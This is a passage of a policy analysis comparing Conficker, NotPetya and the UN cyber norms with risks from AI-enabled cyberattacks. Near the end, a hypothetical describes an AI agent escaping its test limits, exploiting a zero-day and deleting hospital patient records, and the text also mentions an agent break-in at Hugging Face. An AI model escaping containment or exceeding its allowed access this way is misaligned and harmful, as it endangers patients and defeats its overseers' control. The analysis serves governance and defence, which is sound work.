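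This scheme was weak because the lists were predictable. Researchers analysed the worm's code, copied the calculation and worked out weeks ahead which names it would use. They could then register all of them before the worm's author did. They pointed the names at their own servers, which recorded the infected machines that contacted them.

Defenders had tried this in 2008 against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. The security firm FireEye could afford to continue for only about two weeks, and the criminals then regained control. The effort against Conficker nearly failed in the same way. By January 2009 a small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day at its own expense, and on 28 January it asked ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, for financial relief. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), an account by a member of ICANN's security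 staff, also describes how the emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon asked Neustar, the company in charge of names ending in .biz, whether it could help.

The people fighting the worm met in Atlanta on 3 February, at a conference on domain name security. They included Microsoft, ICANN, academic researchers, an FBI agent and the companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. Such companies, called registries, can take a name off the market without buying it. ICANN waived its fees, which no one had asked it to do before. The worm also used Chinese domain names, and the group worried about approaching a registry with close ties to the Chinese government, but China agreed quickly. On 12 February the group announced itself publicly, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. The group later took the name Conficker Working Group.

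The worm's author responded within weeks with a new version, found in late February, that would choose from 50,000 domain names a day starting on 1 April. The names used at least 110 endings (The Rendon Group gives both 110 and 116), most of which belonged to individual countries. The group working to contain the worm had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate.

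The longer list was much harder to block completely. If the group blocked each name with 99.9% reliability, it would have a 78% chance of blocking all 250 names on a given day. To have the same chance with 50,000 names, it could miss only one name in 200,000 on average. But the longer list also had a drawback for the worm's author, because each infected machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If the machines chose at random, only about 1% of them would try a given missed name that day, or 10,000 out of a million.

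Most registries cooperated. Some wanted a court order first, a few thought their national law forbade cooperation, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Some of the worm's randomly generated names matched real ones. One that infected computers were due to contact on 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines. The airline redirected the address in time, but millions of infected computers might otherwise have overwhelmed its website. The group had blocked the names due on 1 April, and nothing happened that day, although television and newspapers had predicted trouble.

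### What the working group did and did not achieve

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group, who also commented on the draft, so the review is mostly the defenders' opinion of their own work. Nearly all thought they had kept the author from using the botnet for a major attack. But they used words like "absolute failure" to describe the effort to clean the infected machines, which some had considered part of the job.

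The group kept the worm's author away from most of the machines with older versions, which were the great majority of those infected, but it never had full control. In March, mistakes in the lists left a few domain names unblocked, and machines with older versions used them to upgrade. The newest version could also pass instructions directly from one infected machine to another, without a domain name. In April, the author used that route to install a program that sent spam and another that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus software.

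As with Y2K, it is uncertain whether this prevented a disaster. The publicity may have scared the author off, and some members suspected that the whole botnet was a distraction or a test of their defences. Nobody has publicly identified the author, so nobody can ask them what they intended.

The cleanup failed because it depended on millions of owners repairing their own computers, whereas a registry can block a domain name for the whole world in one step. Many owners didn't know that anything was wrong, and some had counterfeit copies of Windows and avoided Microsoft's updates. Hospitals cleaned medical equipment and then reinfected it from USB sticks.

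Members also described exhaustion. Most had other jobs and worked on Conficker at night and at weekends, and nobody could hold them to a task. Several thought a paid staff of two to five would have prevented some of the mistakes. When asked whether the group could have handled two such worms at once, one member was confident it could, while another saw no chance. A third believed this had already happened, and that Zeus, a program criminals used to make money, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

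Governments contributed little directly. One member described the American government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although federal money paid for some of the research that analyzed the worm. The national response team joined the mailing list only in mid-March. Members disagreed about whether they had wanted more government involvement. Several thought that a leading role for Washington would have made international cooperation political, and China's registry would probably not have agreed so readily to a request from the Pentagon.

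### Deadlines, enemies and the power to act

An AI-driven attack will not have a date known in advance, so governments will lack the pressure that made 170 of them appoint Year 2000 coordinators. The defenders against Conficker had a deadline only because the worm's author had written 1 April into the code. The nearest substitute for such a deadline is the release date of a new model. A developer that finds its model is good at breaking into software can delay the release and tell the makers of that software how long they have to patch it. That date binds only the developer, and a rival may release a similar model earlier.

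Governments are more likely to share an interest in preventing AI accidents than in preventing deliberate AI attacks. No government wanted its payroll systems to fail in 2000, and none would want an AI agent running out of control in its hospitals' networks. Conficker was a mixed case because it was created deliberately, but it infected almost every country and no state was known to profit from it, so governments had little to lose by helping the Conficker Working Group. If the evidence had pointed to a particular government, that country's domain registry might well have refused to help. States that want to use AI to break into each other's networks have less reason to help one another limit it.

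The biggest difference between the two cases is that Conficker had an author who could respond to the defenders. Year 2000 repairs stayed fixed once they were made, and the cooperation centre could publish everything it knew. The Conficker working group had to assume that the worm's author was reading what it wrote. By late March its main mailing list had at least 300 members, and some feared that the author was one of them. The group needed those people because blocking domain names in 100 countries meant telling 100 registries. A group fighting an AI-assisted attacker would also have to choose between keeping its plans secret and including everyone whose help it needed, and it would have less time to decide. Conficker's author took a couple of weeks to respond to the group's announcement, while a worm that contained an AI agent might change its own methods much faster.

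The working group's main technique would probably fail against such a worm, because it depended on a fixed calculation that defenders could copy and run ahead of time. An agent that chose its own meeting places would leave them nothing to calculate. Defenders might still have a point of control if the attacker rents the agent's model from an AI company, which can close the account much as a registry blocks a domain name. They would lose that control if the attacker runs a stolen or freely available model on his own machines.

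Each owner could fix its own systems for Y2K without asking anyone, but authority to act against Conficker was divided among several parties. Registries could block domain names, ICANN could waive fees, Microsoft could write a patch, only owners could install it, and only the police could make an arrest. With AI, the model's developer also has some of this authority. Piscitello notes that waiting even one day for a court order is too long when the worm produces a new list of domain names every day. ICANN responded by creating a procedure for registries to request an exemption from their contracts during an emergency.

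Legal permission of this kind is worth arranging in advance for AI, but the parties would also have to keep their contact details up to date. ICANN discovered during the outbreak that some of its contact details were wrong and that others were for people who had no authority to block anything.

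## NotPetya: how one attack on Ukraine spread across the world

NotPetya began destroying data on Ukrainian computers on 27 June 2017 and reached at least 65 countries. Unlike the defenders against Conficker, those facing NotPetya did not have months to organise. They also had no point of control, because NotPetya needed no further instructions after its release, while machines infected with Conficker had kept looking for new ones. Ukraine, the United States and Britain later blamed Russia, which was then at war with Ukraine.

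### An update for the tax program

About a million businesses in Ukraine, 80% of the total, filed their taxes with a program called M.E.Doc. *NotPetya*, a case study for Columbia University (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes how the attackers used it. They reportedly stole a password from an employee of the program's maker and exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years. They then carried out a supply-chain attack by hiding a way into customers' computers in the program's updates, which customers installed themselves. A single computer could expose a foreign company. Maersk, a Danish company with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had M.E.Doc on a machine in Odesa.

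Inside a network, NotPetya spread in two ways. It used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The exploit worked only on machines without Microsoft's patch. NotPetya also used Mimikatz, a tool that the French programmer Benjamin Delpy had written to prove that Windows left passwords exposed in a computer's memory. With an administrator's password, the malware could log in to fully patched machines.

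Patching most of a network was not enough to stop NotPetya, as a hypothetical example shows. If a company has patched 99% of its 10,000 computers, NotPetya can still use EternalBlue to infect the other 100. If each of those has a 2% chance of holding an administrator's password in memory, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and NotPetya may be able to use that password to infect all the rest. To get the chance of an exposed password below 10%, the company could leave no more than five machines unpatched.

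WannaCry, a worm that had used EternalBlue six weeks earlier, lacked this second route. It reached about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, but its cost is usually estimated at $4 billion. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* cites about $8 billion. Both figures are below the usual estimate for NotPetya, which hit fewer than half as many countries, so the number of countries infected is a poor measure of the damage.

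NotPetya demanded a ransom, but paying was pointless because nobody could recover the data. Steinberg and colleagues conclude that Russia wanted to punish Ukrainian businesses and any foreign company willing to work in Ukraine. If so, the attack was poorly targeted. About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a guide to international cyber law, but the malware also got into Rosneft and Gazprom, two of Russia's own state-owned energy companies.

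### Maersk's 150 servers

Maersk's computers began failing within minutes. Seventeen of its 76 ports stopped working, and lorries queued outside. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the company's global network. For some time afterwards, they kept records on paper and took orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but none of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that map the network and control who can use which system. Each controller could be rebuilt from the others, but NotPetya destroyed all except one. That one was in Ghana, where a chance power cut had taken the office offline. The internet connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

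This was a common-mode failure within one company. The 150 controllers protected Maersk against separate breakdowns, but they shared a network and a weakness, so they gave little more protection against NotPetya than a single controller would have. One recent copy on a disconnected drive would have protected Maersk better than another hundred servers.

Maersk's technical managers had warned about outdated systems and the lack of barriers between parts of the network. The company had planned and budgeted for a redesign but never carried it out, because the work did not count towards the executives' pay. After the attack, as many as 600 people at a time worked on the recovery. They rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months.

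### Adding up the losses

The *Year in Review* from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, lists the losses that companies had reported by late 2017. Most of the later figures, from Steinberg and colleagues, are higher.

| Company | Reported by late 2017 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | $300 million in one quarter, with similar losses forecast for the next | $870 million |
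| FedEx (deliveries) | $300 million | $400 million |
| Maersk (shipping) | $200–300 million | $250–300 million |
| Mondelez (snacks) | about $150 million | nearly $190 million |
| Nuance (medical transcription) | $68 million | none given |

Together, these five companies lost about $1.8 billion. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion, so other victims, including customers and hauliers who depended on Maersk, would have to account for more than $8 billion. Their losses are harder to check. The attack also caused non-financial harm, forcing Merck to stop production and borrow vaccines from the American emergency stockpile.

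The $10 billion figure is widely accepted but not well tested. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) found five estimates, ranging from $3 billion to $57 billion. He dismisses both extremes and says the other three agree closely, but one of those three, $8 billion, came from his own off-the-cuff remark. Even $57 billion would fall well short of the $100 billion threshold for a global catastrophe.

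### A secret flaw and a late accusation

The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for five years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft, reportedly warned about the Windows flaw it exploited, had patched newer versions of Windows before the leak. Some older versions got a patch only afterwards, and the oldest never did. By late June the flaw was no longer a zero-day and WannaCry had shown the damage it could do, but millions of systems still lacked the patch.

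If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw at the start, owners would have had years to install a patch instead of a few months. Some would still have ignored it, and stolen passwords would have worked just as well. But EternalBlue would have reached fewer machines, and Russia would not have received a ready-made American weapon. The NSA may have thought the intelligence it gained was worth the risk, but the companies later harmed by that decision had no say in it.

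The CIA linked NotPetya to Russian military intelligence in January 2018, about seven months after the attack, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. Maersk had rebuilt its network long before then. The attack had breached voluntary United Nations norms, but any penalty that depended on knowing the culprit had to wait. Public blame is a mild response to $10 billion of damage, and after such a delay it gives a government little reason to refrain from another attack.

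A group like the one that fought Conficker could not have assembled in the few minutes NotPetya took to spread. Only measures already in place, such as earlier disclosure, prompt patching and barriers inside company networks, could have limited the damage.

### The sceptics' case

Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher at the University of Kent, thinks 2017 was probably close to the worst year we should expect, though some people see NotPetya as a warning of something ten times worse. He has compiled the most complete record of past losses, covering 24 events since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars.

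His estimates for the 24 events add up to about $356 billion, although subtotals elsewhere in the paper come to $378 billion. The largest were two email worms, SoBig in 2003 at $73 billion and MyDoom in 2004 at $72.8 billion. NotPetya comes to $13 billion after adjusting for inflation. No single event reached $100 billion, and 2003 was the only year in which combined losses did, at more than $130 billion. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) also finds only one year with losses of at least $100 billion. The average event cost $14.8 billion, and no event since 2009 has cost that much.

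Johansmeyer acknowledges the weakness of his sources, many of which are popular articles listing the worst computer viruses. A bigger problem is his reliance on mi2g, a consultancy that critics accused of spreading fear and that gave no method for its estimates. He used its numbers to help choose his figures for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which together make up 57% of the total. If mi2g exaggerated, past losses were smaller than his total suggests, which strengthens the sceptics' case. But losses would also have declined less since 2004 than they appear to have, because the inflated figures all come from the early years.

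The evidence on how often cyber catastrophes happen is also mixed. Johansmeyer's 2026 paper describes a steep fall in their frequency since 1998, with 14 of the 24 events occurring before 2005. But four occurred in 2023 and 2024, and in an earlier article in The Loop, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, he wrote that such catastrophes were becoming more frequent but less severe.

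Natural disasters cost far more than cyber catastrophes. *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) compares an earlier total of $310 billion in cyber losses with about $4.3 trillion in losses from natural disasters between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times as much. In 2024 alone, natural disasters cost $320 billion by one estimate and $635.8 billion by another.

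He attributes the difference to how easily people can undo the damage. Restoring a computer rarely requires crews to replace equipment on site. A cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 cut off 230,000 people for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week because crews had to replace the more than 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers it had destroyed.

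NotPetya only partly supports this argument. Maersk recovered, but it owed much of its speed to a power cut in Ghana, and restoring a server does not bring back the business lost while it was down. Cyberattacks can also damage physical equipment. In the 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, a few lines of code wrecked a generator, which could not be restored from a backup.

Sceptics also argue that attackers have reasons to hold back. Johansmeyer, in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, puts the cost of cyber catastrophes caused by states at $40 billion over 26 years and says that fear of the worst case has led to "considerable restraint". The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that a large cyberattack on the United States makes sense only for a country prepared to face American conventional forces. The scholar Max Smeets points out that cyberweapons quickly lose their ability to do harm,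 unlike a rifle that still works after decades.

But if states have held back because they feared a disaster, past losses are low partly because of that caution, which makes them weaker evidence of how much damage an attack could do. NotPetya is also a poor example of caution, because its makers either accepted damage around the world, including in Russia, or misjudged how far their malware would spread.

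### Trillion-dollar scenarios

Insurers have published much larger figures for hypothetical attacks. In 2015 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated that a cyberattack that blacked out the north-eastern United States would cost from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In 2017 Lloyd's and the modelling firm Cyence estimated the losses from a major attack on cloud services, the rented computing that many businesses share. The average loss was about $53 billion and the upper figure was $121.4 billion (Fortune, 2017), so only the upper figure is above the catastrophe threshold.

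Lloyd's (2023), using a model built with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, estimated much larger losses from a hypothetical attack on a major payments system. The world would lose $2.2 trillion of output over five years in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the worst, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion. Johansmeyer thinks this "strains credulity", since it is more than ten times the combined cost of all the cyber catastrophes in his record.

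The gap looks smaller when losses are weighted by their probability. Lloyd's put the chances of the three versions of its attack at 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% over five years, or 3.94% in total. Multiplying 3.94% by $3.5 trillion gives an expected loss of about $140 billion, or $28 billion a year. The losses in Johansmeyer's record average about $13 billion a year. The expected annual loss is therefore roughly twice the recorded average, although the two sources' worst cases are still very far apart.

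We can't conclude much from the absence of such an attack so far. If the chance had been 3.94% in every five-year period, the chance of seeing none in 25 years would be 0.9606^5, or about 82%. We can learn a lot about ordinary bad years from past losses, but very little about an event that rare.

The Lloyd's estimate may still be wrong. Its probabilities come from a judgement about several risk factors, since there is no history of such attacks to count. The result must also depend heavily on how long payments stay down and whether people can pay another way. Lloyd's handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums, so it gains when companies worry about this risk, while Johansmeyer works in reinsurance, which gains when investors believe that the losses have a limit.

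The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2018) used data on actual attacks on financial firms in 50 countries to simulate many possible years of losses, based on how often attacks occurred and how the size of losses varied. In the average simulated year, banks lost about $100 billion, or 9% of their net income. With twice as many attacks and more contagion between firms, losses rose to between $270 billion and $350 billion. These are yearly totals for many attacks, so they are not estimates of the loss from a single catastrophe.

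The IMF called its results illustrative, and they look too high. In a 2024 chapter for the IMF, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues counted almost $12 billion in direct losses that financial firms reported over two decades. That is about $0.6 billion a year, less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate. Firms leave out many indirect costs and don't report every attack, but underreporting would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference.

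The 2024 chapter shows how uneven the losses are. Half of the reported losses were below about $0.4 million, but the statistical model suggests that the worst incident in a country would cost a firm $2.5 billion once every ten years. Barbosa and colleagues also describe how one firm's trouble could spread, for example if depositors withdrew their money from a bank after an attack, or if a payment service with no substitute failed. They note that no cyber incident had yet destabilised the financial system.

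### Which of these arguments AI could weaken

AI weakens the argument from past losses more than it weakens the other arguments, because those losses occurred when skilled attackers were scarce. Even the makers of NotPetya relied on two tools written by others, EternalBlue and Mimikatz. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues expect AI to reduce the expertise, time and coordination an attack requires. They worry less about new kinds of attack than about the number and speed of familiar ones. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that attackers could find and target weaknesses in several widely used systems at once. An attack with three exploits as good as EternalBlue would be much harder to contain than NotPetya.

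How fast attacks spread is a less convincing reason for alarm than how fast attackers can prepare them, which has changed more. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first computer, 65% less than a year before. That is worrying for a company that needs two hours to disconnect its network, as Maersk did. But NotPetya already spread too fast for Maersk's staff to stop it in 2017, without any AI.

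Smeets's point about short-lived weapons also becomes weaker if AI can replace an exploit soon after a patch makes it useless. But AI can also shorten the life of each exploit by helping defenders find the flaw first. However, Adrian and colleagues warn that institutions in poorer countries, which use the same global software, may take longer to install patches, so attackers could still use a flaw there after richer countries have fixed it.

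The reasons for restraint still apply to most governments and established criminals, but less so to people who have only recently become able to carry out a large attack. An AI agent that breaks into systems without instructions may not consider retaliation at all. Even a cautious government could repeat the mistake that NotPetya's makers may have made, and more attacks would make that more likely.

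The comparison with natural disasters still largely holds with AI, but it was never a good reason to rule out a catastrophe as defined here. Hurricane Katrina caused $108 billion in damage, so $100 billion is roughly the cost of one very bad hurricane. Someone could accept that a cyberattack might do that much damage and still agree with Johansmeyer that the world economy would absorb it. The remaining disagreement would be over deaths and whether hospitals and payment systems could fail in many countries at once.

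The argument that people can repair digital damage holds up best. AI does not make it harder to restore a server from a clean copy, and Adrian and colleagues expect it to help staff isolate infected systems and decide what to restore first. But repair takes people as well as backups. If 1,000 companies at once each needed 600 people, as Maersk did, no consulting firm could supply all 600,000. Johansmeyer wants governments to put more effort into recovery. Adrian and colleagues, who are far more worried about AI, also make recovery a priority, along with barriers that stop an intruder from moving through a network.

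## United Nations rules for states in cyberspace, and the Paris Call

The United Nations already had rules against attacks like NotPetya when it spread in 2017. In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including Russia and the United States, had agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The norms are voluntary, so they create no legal duties of their own and carry no penalty, but they are still the closest thing governments have to common rules on cyberattacks. The experts did not have AI agents in mind, so the norms are a useful test of whether early rules can cover an unforeseen danger.

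France launched the Paris Call, a 2018 declaration, to include the companies and civil society groups that had little say at the United Nations.

### How twenty governments agreed

In 1999 the UN General Assembly recognised that information technology could threaten international security, and it later set up a series of small groups of government experts to study this. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes their slow progress. The 2010 group found that states had no shared understanding of which norms applied. The 2013 group agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, covers what states do in cyberspace, which according to Just Security was the first time government experts had agreed on this.

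The next group met for four one-week sessions between July 2014 and June 2015, and set out the eleven norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The experts reached consensus on the text, which is easier among 20 states than among all 193 UN members. The General Assembly then welcomed the report without a vote and called on every member to be guided by it. This process produced a common standard quickly, but Iran and Cuba later complained that most states had played no part in writing it.

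The text was a compromise between the United States and Russia. In *The 2015 GGE Report*, Grigsby (2015), at the Council on Foreign Relations, credits the United States with the norms against attacking critical infrastructure and emergency response teams, and the norm on answering requests for help. Russia asked at the last minute for the passage stating that states should substantiate their accusations, and that an attack's apparent origin in a country may not be enough to blame that country's government. Grigsby expected both sides to claim victory, but did not think the result was a breakthrough.

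### What the norms ask of states

Under the norm on critical infrastructure, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages such infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public. But the norm covers only a state's activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it adds less to existing law than it seems to. Each state also decides which of its systems are critical. Grigsby counted sixteen critical sectors in the United States and nine in Germany. The American list includes film studios, so North Korea's attack on Sony was probably an attack on critical infrastructure. Because the norm protects so many systems, it gives attackers little idea of which ones they should avoid above all.

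A state should also not knowingly allow others to use its territory for "internationally wrongful acts", a legal term for breaches of a state's international obligations. In 2021 another United Nations expert group added guidance on each norm. Under this guidance, a state that learns of such an act being committed from its territory should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end it, but does not have to monitor all activity on its networks. Governments disagree about whether the norm is only voluntary or already a legal duty. Kastelic lists Israel and Portugal among those that consider it voluntary, and the European Union and Iran among those that consider it a legal duty.

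Under another norm, states should respond when a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack requests help, and should act on requests to stop attacks from their own territory. Grigsby thought this significant, though it sounds banal, because national emergency response teams sometimes left each other's requests unanswered for days. Many of the contacts in a 24-hour network that the G8 countries had set up against cybercrime did not pick up the phone.

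States should also encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly and should share information about remedies. This norm supports coordinated disclosure but does not clearly commit a government to reporting the flaws its own spies find. The NSA continued to keep EternalBlue secret after the United States agreed to the norm, and could argue that it had broken no promise.

Under the other seven norms, states should cooperate on security, exchange information about terrorists and criminals, respect human rights online, protect their own critical infrastructure, keep supply chains trustworthy, avoid harming each other's emergency response teams, and consider all the evidence before blaming anyone. The 2015 group accepted that developing countries might not be able to do all this until they had the necessary skills and equipment.

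### A permanent forum, and what it has done about AI

From 2018 the United Nations ran two parallel sets of talks, one among a small group of experts and the other in a working group open to all members. Both groups endorsed the 2015 norms. A second open working group held eleven sessions between 2021 and July 2025. Delegations spoke about norms more than 800 times, by Kastelic's count, but did not agree on any new ones.

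The working group produced a draft checklist for putting the norms into practice and a global directory of official contacts for cyber incidents. The directory is useful because separate arrangements between every pair of UN members would number 18,528. Ghana welcomed it in July 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia wants to improve it. But a list of contacts is not enough on its own, as ICANN found when its contact details turned out to be wrong during the Conficker outbreak.

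The working group's successor, the Global Mechanism, is the first permanent UN body to address cybersecurity as a matter of international security. The General Assembly established it on 5 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, and it held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026. *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), an essay from the European cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, explains how it will work. The members meet every year and hold a conference every fifth year to review the arrangements. Two smaller groups, one on specific threats and one on helping states build their skills, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Decisions require consensus, so any state can block one.

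Now that the talks are permanent, delegates no longer have to spend time arguing about what will replace them, but they have also lost the deadline that used to push them to agree. The deadline for the Year 2000 problem helped keep officials honest, and EU Cyber Direct is unsure whether a review conference four years away can put similar pressure on negotiators.

States in the UN cyber talks have voiced concern about AI but have so far made little progress on rules for it. The second working group had no mandate to address AI, but its final report noted the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings. Some states, including South Africa and Bangladesh, wanted to add norms for new technologies such as AI, but none of the proposals won consensus.

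The Global Mechanism can take up AI more easily because it sets its agenda over time. Its first chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct sees a chance to connect the two, but warns that they could easily remain separate even with López helping to lead both. Access Now, a digital rights group, urged the Mechanism's July session to address the security risks of AI, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). That session, held in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, settled the agendas for the 2026 and 2027 meetings.

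### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose a company in state A is testing an AI agent. The agent gets past the limits of the test, uses a zero-day to enter a hospital network in state B, and deletes patient records. The hospital has to cancel operations. Neither the company nor A's government intended any of this.

State A has not violated the norm on critical infrastructure, which covers only what a state does or knowingly supports. It would have violated the norm if its government had deliberately directed the agent at the hospital. State A would still have been responsible if it had used the company to do this on its behalf, because the 2021 experts reaffirmed that states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts.

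The norm on territory applies once A learns of the attack, most likely from B. Under the 2021 guidance, A should acknowledge B's message, which does not mean accepting B's account, and then investigate. It should also take reasonable steps to stop the agent, perhaps by telling the company to shut it down. If the agent runs on rented servers in a third country, that country should also act once it knows, because the guidance also covers attacks that pass through a state's territory.

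But it is unclear whether a private company's accident is an internationally wrongful act. The guidance partly avoids this problem, since A should help B find out whether such an act took place. That gives a willing government enough basis to cooperate, but a reluctant one could spend weeks disputing the definition.

State B can also ask for help. The 2021 guidance names health care as critical infrastructure, so State A should offer whatever help it reasonably can. The most valuable help would probably be the company's logs, which might show which machines the agent reached and what it changed. The wording is again a problem, because the norm is about "malicious" acts and nobody in this case meant any harm.

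For its part, B should protect its own hospitals, and before blaming A it should consider the wider context and consult A's authorities. The norm against hasty blame could be the most valuable of the eleven after an accident, because a government that sees an intruder in its hospitals may assume that a rival sent it. A should also encourage the company to report the zero-day to the software's maker, so that other hospitals can get a patch.

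The most serious gap concerns early warning. Under the 2021 guidance, the victim should notify the country where the attack began. This makes sense for an ordinary hack, which the victim usually notices first, but the developer of an AI agent may know before the victim does. None of the norms clearly requires A to warn B, and they require nothing of the company because they are addressed to states. They also contain no rules on compensation or safe testing of agents. The 2021 guidance does suggest that states consider requiring technology suppliers to build in security throughout a product's life. A could apply this suggestion to AI companies but is not required to.

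### The Paris Call and the people outside the room

Private companies own and control most of the infrastructure that the norms are meant to protect, but only governments have a vote at the United Nations. Outsiders can help interpret the rules. The United Nations' *Civil Society and Disarmament 2017* (2017), for example, is a commentary on the eleven norms by scholars and other experts who answered an open call. Joining the talks is much harder. When 92 organisations applied to take part in the Global Mechanism, states blocked 50 of them. Any state can block an applicant without giving a reason. According to EU Cyber Direct, many of the 50 run networks or study attacks on them. Defenders of this procedure say that all the member states agreed to it.

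The Paris Call has no such barrier, and companies and civil society groups can join it alongside governments. In 2019 Kavanagh doubted whether voluntary promises would change anyone's behaviour. In February 2025 the Call's community published a more practical proposal for the AI summit in Paris. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) argued that twenty years of cyber policy could serve as a model for governing hostile uses of AI. They thought it a better model than nuclear or aviation rules because cyber policy also deals with a fast-changing technology.

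The contributors included Microsoft, Google Cloud's security business Mandiant, Cloudflare and several other security companies. Interpol and the UN's disarmament research institute also took part, as did academic centres such as the one at Berkeley that had published Newman's report in 2019. The work drew on five workshops and a survey of 50 people from 20 countries, most of them in Europe and North America. The group was in one sense broader than a UN expert committee, but it included few people from poorer countries. Rice and Lindsey Curtet were aware of this problem and cite a UN advisory body's finding that seven countries had joined all of seven AI initiatives outside the United Nations, while 118 had joined none.

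Rice and Lindsey Curtet list four achievements of cyber policy: governments built some trust through regular talks, agreed that international law applies online, gave those outside government a larger role, and set up practical networks for particular problems. The networks have the most concrete evidence. An Interpol centre where police work with industry experts has sent more than 800 reports to police in over 150 countries since 2017, and 68 members cooperate against ransomware through the International Counter Ransomware Initiative. These figures measure activity, and nobody knows how many attacks it prevented. Rice and Lindsey Curtet also describe slow negotiations, trouble deciding which threats to tackle first, overlapping rules and weak enforcement.

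Their main proposal is a five-step method for deciding when AI needs new international rules. Policymakers check whether an existing cyber framework covers the risk and whether it works well enough. They then identify the gaps, compare the cost of adapting the framework with the cost of a new one, and choose between them. In the hospital case, the existing norms cover the victim but don't provide for a warning from the developer's side. Governments could fill that gap by requiring companies to report an escaped agent to their own authorities, who would pass on the warning through the UN directory. This would be far cheaper than creating a new institution, so the method favours adapting the existing framework.

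The method is sensible, but its scope is too narrow. Rice and Lindsey Curtet cover hostile uses of AI but not malfunctions, so the hospital accident would formally fall outside their proposal. They also assume that AI will make attacks faster, more frequent and available to more people without changing their basic nature in the short term. They based this partly on reports by Google and OpenAI from late 2024 and early 2025, which had found no truly new kinds of attack, but they also warned that AI agents might cause attacks through unintended behaviour and that the evidence could soon change. The break-in at Hugging Face, which had no human attacker, suggests that they should have given that warning more weight.

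Rice and Lindsey Curtet also want AI developers to share what they know about attackers' use of their models, with clear rules for reporting it. Developers can see this misuse better than anyone else, sometimes before it does harm. They recommend more investment in AI for cyber defence as well. Some of the contributing companies sell such products, and Microsoft, Trend Micro and WithSecure helped pay for the work, so that advice deserves a little more scepticism. The proposal for reporting rules is more credible in this respect, because the rules would also burden Microsoft and Google.

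### Rules without penalties

Critics of the norms can point out that Russia helped write them, and that the United States and Britain hold it responsible for the NotPetya attack two years later. During the second working group, many states also cited cyber operations in armed conflicts as breaches of the norms. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an independent body to hold states accountable for malicious conduct in cyberspace. The working group preferred tools that let governments assess themselves, but Russia, Iran and other states objected even to these. The group's final report did not explicitly mention a voluntary survey that many other states had found useful.

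Defenders reply that the norms were always meant to set a standard by which other states could judge behaviour. A shared standard helps several governments accuse a state jointly, because they can name the norm it broke. The accused state will find it hard to call the rule a Western invention if its own expert agreed to it. Rice and Lindsey Curtet write that public accusations can clarify which rules an attacker has violated, but that governments make them too rarely to deter much.

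States making a joint accusation need to agree on the facts as well as on the standard. Some governments regard attribution as a decision for each state to make alone, while others dismiss such findings as political. China, Cuba and Pakistan have called for an impartial international body to handle attribution. Kastelic points out that the working group's final report did not record this debate. AI agents make attribution more difficult. Even if a company's logs prove that its agent did the damage, they may not show whether anyone intended it, and interactions between several agents could make the cause even harder to trace.

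The record shows that the norms don't stop a determined state. They may still deter some attacks, but nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and decided against. The defenders' argument that the norms are useful after an attack is reasonable, but hospitals need attacks to be prevented.

### A treaty, or better use of the norms

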